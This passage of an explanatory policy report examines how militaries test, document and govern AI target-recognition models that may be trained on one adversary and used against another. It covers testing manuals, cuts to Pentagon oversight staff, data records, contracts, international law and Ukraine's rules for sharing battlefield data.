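The independent test set must share no images with the other data sets and must represent real operations. It must include out-of-distribution examples to show whether the model works under "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". It may contain synthetic data, but test plans must clearly identify which data is synthetic. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test set differs from the training set and how closely it matches the environment where the force will use the system.

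These rules would allow a held-out-adversary test but do not explicitly require one. A test set with new weather but the same adversary as the training data could meet the requirement for out-of-distribution examples. The manual also does not require a separate score for each adversary, so a programme could still report an average like the 91.5% figure.

The manual's rules for systems already in use are more specific. Each programme needs a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift promptly and support ways to return to earlier versions or "safer modes". The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it covers a vehicle classifier but not a language model that summarises intercepted messages.

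Separate guidebooks cover developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building a system. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September.

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, whose first part is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024). A later ministry report still calls JSP 936 the principal framework. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it requires teams to demonstrate performance across operational contexts, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, to monitor performance continuously, and to ensure that a system works reliably within its operational design domain. A new adversary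 could count as a change of context, but the firm's summary does not mention that case.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a paper by a working group of the European Defence Agency (an EU body separate from NATO), is more technical. It defines a model's testability by how effectively and efficiently testers can set criteria for its operational design domain and check whether the model meets them.

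### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon office that issued the American manual, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

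Some later accounts describe a larger cut because they count authorised posts, many of them vacant. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had ended or finished testing. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

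The cuts leave fewer people outside the armed services who can question a test plan, though the services' own test teams can still run tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told GAO that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, though GAO did not identify a case in which that had happened.

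The Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues guidance on testing AI, reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. The Pentagon then placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering, after a wave of departures among the office's senior and technical staff, as MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had helped it work faster and focus on delivering software.

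The office's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. Both figures come from an October 2026 report by GAO, which also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead.

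Outsiders can also see fewer test results. By August 2026 the operational test office had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view and required a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI on the reports to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for a recognition model, since an enemy could learn from published scores for each adversary which vehicles the model misses. But members of Congress objected that publication helps ensure the Pentagon fixes serious faults. The Pentagon could withhold the scores and still publish how it designed a test, such as whether it held out a whole adversary and how many separate vehicles it used.

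## What data-governance rules are proposed, and whom do they bind?

Most proposals for governing military training data would have armed forces record the data used to train a model and approve the model only for similar conditions. Few of these proposals are binding. The most detailed requirements are orders that defence ministries give their own staff, and the international declarations are voluntary. The laws of war bind every armed force, and although none of their rules mentions bias, some lawyers argue that they already require forces to reduce it in their models.

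### A record of what the data shows

Experts consulted by SIPRI said that operators should know what the training data represents, how people labelled it, how engineers trained the model and how it performed in tests. For an invented vehicle detector, a short record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Vehicle detector VD-3, version 3.2 |
| Where and when | 48,000 drone images from the plains along the northern border, April to October 2025 |
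| Of whom | 410 military vehicles, all Adversary A's, and 2,100 civilian vehicles |
| Sensor | Colour cameras at 300 to 1,500 metres, daylight only |
| Known gaps | No snow; all 12 missile launchers filmed at one base |
| Labels | Two analysts per image, who disagreed on 6% |
| Test results | Adversary A, vehicles kept out of training: 88% found, 1% of civilian vehicles flagged. Adversary B: not tested |
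| Approved use | Finding Adversary A's vehicles on the northern plains by day, April to October, with an analyst confirming each alert |
| New approval | Needed for any other adversary, theatre, season or sensor, and by 1 March 2027 in any case |
| Errors and rejected alerts | Stored with the image, model version and analyst's reason |

If the force prepares to fight Adversary B, an officer can see from the record that the training images include none of B's vehicles and that nobody has tested the model on them. The officer could not learn this from the 88% score alone. A similar record for Maven in early 2022 would have shown that its models had learned little about tanks or snow.

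According to the entry on launchers, the base could become a shortcut feature. Engineers would notice this only if they counted each vehicle type separately at each location.

A record cannot show how badly the model will do against Adversary B, and its quality depends on the information available to whoever compiles it. For example, if the detector was built on a foundation model, the company that pretrained that model may not have disclosed which images it used.

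### Approval for a named adversary and place

The approved-use entry records the model's operational design domain. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2026, finds that several national and international sets of principles already call for "explicit, well-defined uses". A use such as "finding military vehicles in drone video" is well defined but covers every army in the world. The entry also has to name the adversary and the theatre to reveal that a model was fitted to the wrong adversary.

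A force can require fresh approval before it moves a model to another theatre. It may not notice when the adversary's equipment changes, so an expiry date on the approval forces a review even if nobody has reported a change.

Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted tighter limits on autonomous weapons, which attack without further human intervention. They would keep such weapons out of populated areas and allow their use only against objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons store, and not against people or against buildings that become targets because of how they are used. Models would then depend less on information about local habits. The problem would remain for vehicles, because a tank from any army is military by nature and a model can still fail to recognise it.

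### Keeping rejected targets and errors

Records of what analysts rejected can reveal a failure that the tests missed. According to JINSA, the Israeli military lacked such records in 2021. If analysts rejected 10% of a detector's 200 daily alerts in one theatre and 40% in the next (invented figures), rejections would rise from 20 to 80 a day, and the change would be obvious within days. The cause could be unfamiliar vehicles or a smaller share of military vehicles, and engineers would need the stored images to tell which.

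They would also need the analyst's reason. An analyst can reject a target because it is a bus or because it is a tank too close to a hospital, but the recognition model made a mistake only in the first case. If engineers used both as examples of non-targets, they would teach the model that some real tanks are not tanks.

To measure what the model missed, a force must also keep records of vehicles found by patrols, other sensors or later searches, and match them with the footage the model processed. Many forces do not keep enough data for that. Lawfare quotes a complaint from the US Navy's surface forces that they capture only "minuscule percentages" of their data, too little to train any model.

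### What a buyer can put in a contract

Governments used to collect and manage most battlefield data themselves, but private technology companies now lead that work, according to Taddeo, Kot and Nebe (2026). A force may therefore have to ask a supplier for the facts that belong in the record. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. SIPRI could not establish how many states take this position, and companies have commercial reasons to refuse access.

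A contract is one of the few ways to enforce a data rule against a company. In its procurement report, SIPRI describes the contract stage as settling what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. For VD-3, the buyer could demand the data record, the right to test the model on images the supplier has never had, notice of every retraining, and a repair or refund if the model fails in the conditions it was sold for. The Pentagon's responsible-AI plan calls for similar standard contract language, covering independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when a force cannot use a system in keeping with its ethical principles.

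SIPRI also wants states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and documentation. A published error rate will not help much unless the state also specifies whose vehicles it covers. A supplier could meet a 5% limit on missed tanks by testing its model on the same tanks used to train it.

The buyer then needs someone who can check the supplier's claims. In November 2025 Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot "AI Model Arena" with the company Advai to compare models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The pilot could catch a model fitted to one adversary if the benchmarks include others. Smaller states without a test centre might start with the five governance questions in Arguello's policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*,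 which are meant to be asked before signing a military AI contract. She also warns that importing the software can make a state dependent on its supplier. If only the supplier can retrain the model, the state has to wait for it to do so when the adversary changes.

A British company that trains a detector in Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian training platform, never gets the footage, so it cannot tell a buyer such as the British defence ministry how many separate tanks the images show or where Ukrainian drones filmed them. Ukraine would have to supply that part of the record itself. It could do so without releasing any footage, although a count of vehicles by place and month might still reveal something about its operations.

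### Orders, declarations and advice

The best-known American order is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The current version dates from January 2023, and SIPRI's procurement report treated the directive as current policy in February 2026.

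The wording on bias comes from the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The "equitable" principle commits the department to taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. It is unclear whether this covers a model that misses another army's tanks. SIPRI notes that the sets of principles do not specify which kinds of bias they mean, and the word "equitable" suggests a concern with unfair treatment of people. The "reliable" principle and the directive's testing rules give officials firmer grounds for rejecting a model that nobody has tested on the new adversary.

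The directive covers weapons, so a decision-support system that only recommends targets does not need the senior review it requires. The ethical principles apply to such software but contain no comparable approval step. Because the directive is an internal order, the department can waive or replace it without asking Congress.

Britain's JSP 936 is an order from the Ministry of Defence to its own staff. Under it, each command has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. But SIPRI found that the ministry's new procurement model, adopted in 2024, limits digital programmes to three years without explaining how responsible-AI commitments fit into the faster process.

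The United States led the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it accept non-binding commitments, which include minimising unintended bias, defining each system's uses and keeping its development open to audit by their own defence staff. An auditor who could examine the data sources could notice that they cover only one adversary, but the declaration gives other states no inspection rights.

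The other main process is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that began in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, led by South Korea and the Netherlands, produced a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Support has since weakened. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

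The Dutch foreign ministry also launched an expert commission, GC REAIM, at the 2023 summit. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. It is advice to states, which have not negotiated the text or agreed to follow it.

| Force | Main examples | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Every party to an armed conflict |
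| Binding law | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that have joined the protocol |
| Internal orders | Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 | The ministry's own staff, until it changes the order |
| Voluntary declarations | The US-led declaration, the REAIM documents | Nobody in law; endorsing states face political pressure |
| Expert advice | GC REAIM, SIPRI, Arguello | Nobody |

Documents that deal more closely with training data tend to have less legal force. SIPRI's two reports discuss the contents of data sets in some detail but are not binding, and the law that binds everyone does not address training data.

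### Is reducing bias already a legal duty?

Bruun and Bo argue that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. By bias they mean discriminatory bias, but most of the argument applies equally to a model that mistakes an unfamiliar bus for a military truck. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. The laws of war require forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
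2. These duties begin before the attack. They cover planning, and arguably the choice of training data and proxies.
3. A model trained on unrepresentative data will foreseeably mistake some civilians for threats or fail to detect them.
4. Forces can feasibly reduce that risk through better data, testing, limits on use and checks against other sources.
5. A force can break these rules through negligence, without intending any harm.

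A force that neglects those steps may therefore have broken the law. Suppose an analyst approves a biased recommendation without checking it against anything else or considering that the model might be wrong. On SIPRI's reading, this would breach the duty to take precautions rather than the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians.

The second premise is the most contested. The treaty places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who selected images three years earlier neither planned the attack nor decided upon it. Bruun and Bo answer that the state also has wider duties to take constant care and to ensure respect for the law, which apply throughout. But SIPRI acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what diligence those duties require. Many models are also built on commercial foundation models, whose makers could hardly have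 foreseen a particular war.

Even if the duty covers the choice of data, the harm must be foreseeable. Commanders are judged on what a reasonable person could have expected at the time, not on what an investigation found later. If a data record lists adversary B as untested, nobody can plausibly claim that the model's errors against B were unforeseeable. A cautious ministry might therefore prefer to keep no record, although deliberately failing to check could itself be negligent.

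Another objection rests on the word "feasible". Feasibility depends on the circumstances, including military ones, and a force under attack may have no better data and no time to collect any. Using the biased model could also be the more careful choice if tired analysts working without it would mistake more buses for military trucks. The argument is therefore stronger against a force that had footage of the new theatre and ignored it than against one that had none.

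SIPRI argues that forces' discretion over the features they use to identify targets ends where a criterion is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors. It is responding to the view that the law makes this discretion broad.

Bruun and Bo also consider the ban on "adverse distinction", the closest thing in the laws of war to a ban on discrimination. It clearly protects prisoners and others in a force's power, but states have not settled whether it applies to targeting. Even if it does, it would fit many cases of data bias poorly, because a detector that does worse in cities than on farmland may harm more people without treating anyone differently by race, religion or a similar trait.

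The legal case for some kind of duty is reasonable, but what the duty would require remains vague, and Bruun and Bo themselves leave that for states and experts to work out. The duty would also cover only part of the failure, because these rules protect civilians and do not oblige a force to find enemy tanks.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

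SIPRI suggests using these reviews to check whether a model's data represents the place where a force intends to use the model. Reviewers could also require training data from several contexts, or test whether errors affect some groups more than others. A reviewer would rarely find a vehicle detector unlawful everywhere, and would more likely approve it with conditions, which the approved-use entry could state for VD-3.

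The protocol does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it is unclear whether decision-support systems need a review. An autonomous drone that carries VD-3 is plainly a weapon. If VD-3 runs on a server and sends alerts to an analyst, a lawyer could argue that it is only a source of information, like a map or a radio. Another could reply that software which proposes most of a force's targets shapes its attacks as much as a missile's guidance system does, and is therefore a means or method of warfare. The second argument is stronger for a system built for targeting than for a general database. SIPRI concludes only that some military AI may fall outside the article. A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing such software anyway.

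The word "new" causes more trouble for a model that is used against different adversaries. Engineers may retrain VD-3 every month, and the treaty does not specify how much has to change before version 3.3 counts as a new weapon. The most important case here is when a force takes version 3.2, unchanged, to another war, where it makes different mistakes. A state could decide that a new expected use calls for a new review, but a narrow reading of the article would not require one. The approved-use statement closes this gap because a change of adversary itself triggers a new approval.

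### Terms for sharing battlefield data

Ukraine has the most developed public rules for sharing combat data. On 12 March 2026, its government adopted Resolution No. 310. The law firm Asters describes the resolution as the procedure for an experimental project on military AI products. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said that day that the project lets partners train models for unmanned systems on real battlefield data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

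Companies that use Ukraine's data sign a licensing agreement with its Ministry of Defence. The ministry rejects applicants that are under sanctions, operate in occupied territory, own businesses in Russia, or have owners or managers with ties to Russia. Ukraine gives free access in return for software licences, which recover some of the value of its data. Lawfare argues that the structure of such deals matters because valuable data does not guarantee leverage.

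These entry criteria exclude companies that might help Russia. None of the criteria on the ministry's page covers where a company will use the finished model or whether the data suits that place. A company could meet them all and then sell a detector trained on Russian vehicles to a force in Asia. Ukraine has little reason to prevent this, so the buyer would have to check whether the training data suits its needs.

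Private sales of footage, such as Enabled Intelligence's, have looser public rules. Situational Intelligence's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* (2026), a short notice of an article dated 4 September, calls the data a "gold mine" for the defence sector and says it will long outlast the wars it comes from. A proposal in MIT Technology Review would treat transfers of such data like controlled arms transfers.

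An arms exporter normally needs a government licence and must name the end user, who cannot resell the arms without consent. Applying the same rules to data would give governments a list of who holds which data, and they could attach the data record to the licence. But a buyer can copy video in minutes, which is impossible with a tank. The buyer can also train a model on the footage, delete the footage and pass on the model, which keeps much of the footage's military value, so controls would have to cover trained models too. Ukraine addresses the copying problem more directly by keeping the footage in an isolated computing environment and never handing it over.

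Licensing would mostly decide who may use the data. An approved ally could still lawfully train a model on footage of a different army from the one it will be used against. Strict controls might make that more likely if they kept allies from combining footage of several adversaries.

### Delay, secrecy and surveillance

Ukraine's digital ministry does not plan to regulate military AI because it fears that rules would slow innovation. Companies that want to sell through Brave1, the state body that connects the army with developers, reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. Ukraine adopted AI-guided drones partly because it was short of tanks and artillery and Russian jamming cut the links between pilots and their drones. Soldiers can die while they wait for approvals, and SIPRI notes that an advantage from AI can vanish within months as the enemy adapts.

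That choice is defensible for Ukraine because its developers build models for the current war from recent footage of the enemy, which makes the wrong-adversary problem less acute. A country that buys those models in peacetime has more time and more need to check them. SIPRI argues that clear requirements can even save time, since suppliers would not have to rebuild a finished system, but it gives no figures. Engineers can fill in much of a data record with little effort as they collect the images, but reconstructing it three years later is far harder.

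Secrecy is a better reason to restrict access to a training-data record than to keep no record at all. The operators and commanders who rely on the model still need to know about its gaps, and they already handle secret documents. Disclosure between allies, or between a company and its customer, is harder. An outside evaluator that both sides trust could examine the images and report only what they cover. This would protect the images, but the buyer would have to rely on the evaluator's word.

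The conflict with privacy is harder to resolve. To avoid treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of militancy, a force has to know how many ordinary people use them, which means collecting data on those people. Some of SIPRI's experts called surveillance the flip side of more local data. A file of rejected targets raises the same concern, because it would list people whom analysts had investigated and cleared. A force that gathers such data to protect civilians can also use it to find targets.

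Vehicle models intrude less on privacy than models of people, because engineers can train them on pictures of local buses, tractors and ambulances with faces and number plates blurred. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to leave civilian traffic out of VD-3's training data. It is a serious objection to building a behavioural model of an entire population, and a force could decide not to build a model of people because it would need more intrusive data than the force is prepared to collect.

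### American policy in 2026

The United States has prioritised speed in adopting military AI. In January 2026 Hegseth directed his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, arguing in his memo that moving too slowly carries greater risks than imperfect alignment. In March, Reuters reported that his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a lasting place in the budget and makes it easier for all the services to adopt. Feinberg said the aim was to give troops the latest tools to detect, deter and dominate adversaries.

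As Maven spreads to more theatres, more of its users will depend on data collected elsewhere. Wider adoption could also help correct this problem, because a single programme with steady funding can gather images from every command and keep one set of records. Which effect is larger depends on whether the department asks for new tests as each command adopts the system.

Meanwhile, the department has cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, including nine of the ten posts at Central Command. Part of their work was noticing when a model or a database was wrong about civilians. Hegseth's general argument for fewer constraints on commanders, which he made to senior officers in September 2025, is that restrictive rules of engagement had held American troops back, but this does not explain who will now notice those errors.

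The directive, the ethical principles and the plan for standard contract terms were still official policy when SIPRI reviewed them in February, but SIPRI found no public explanation of how officials should apply them under shortened deadlines. The same question had already arisen with Replicator, a 2023 programme that aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.
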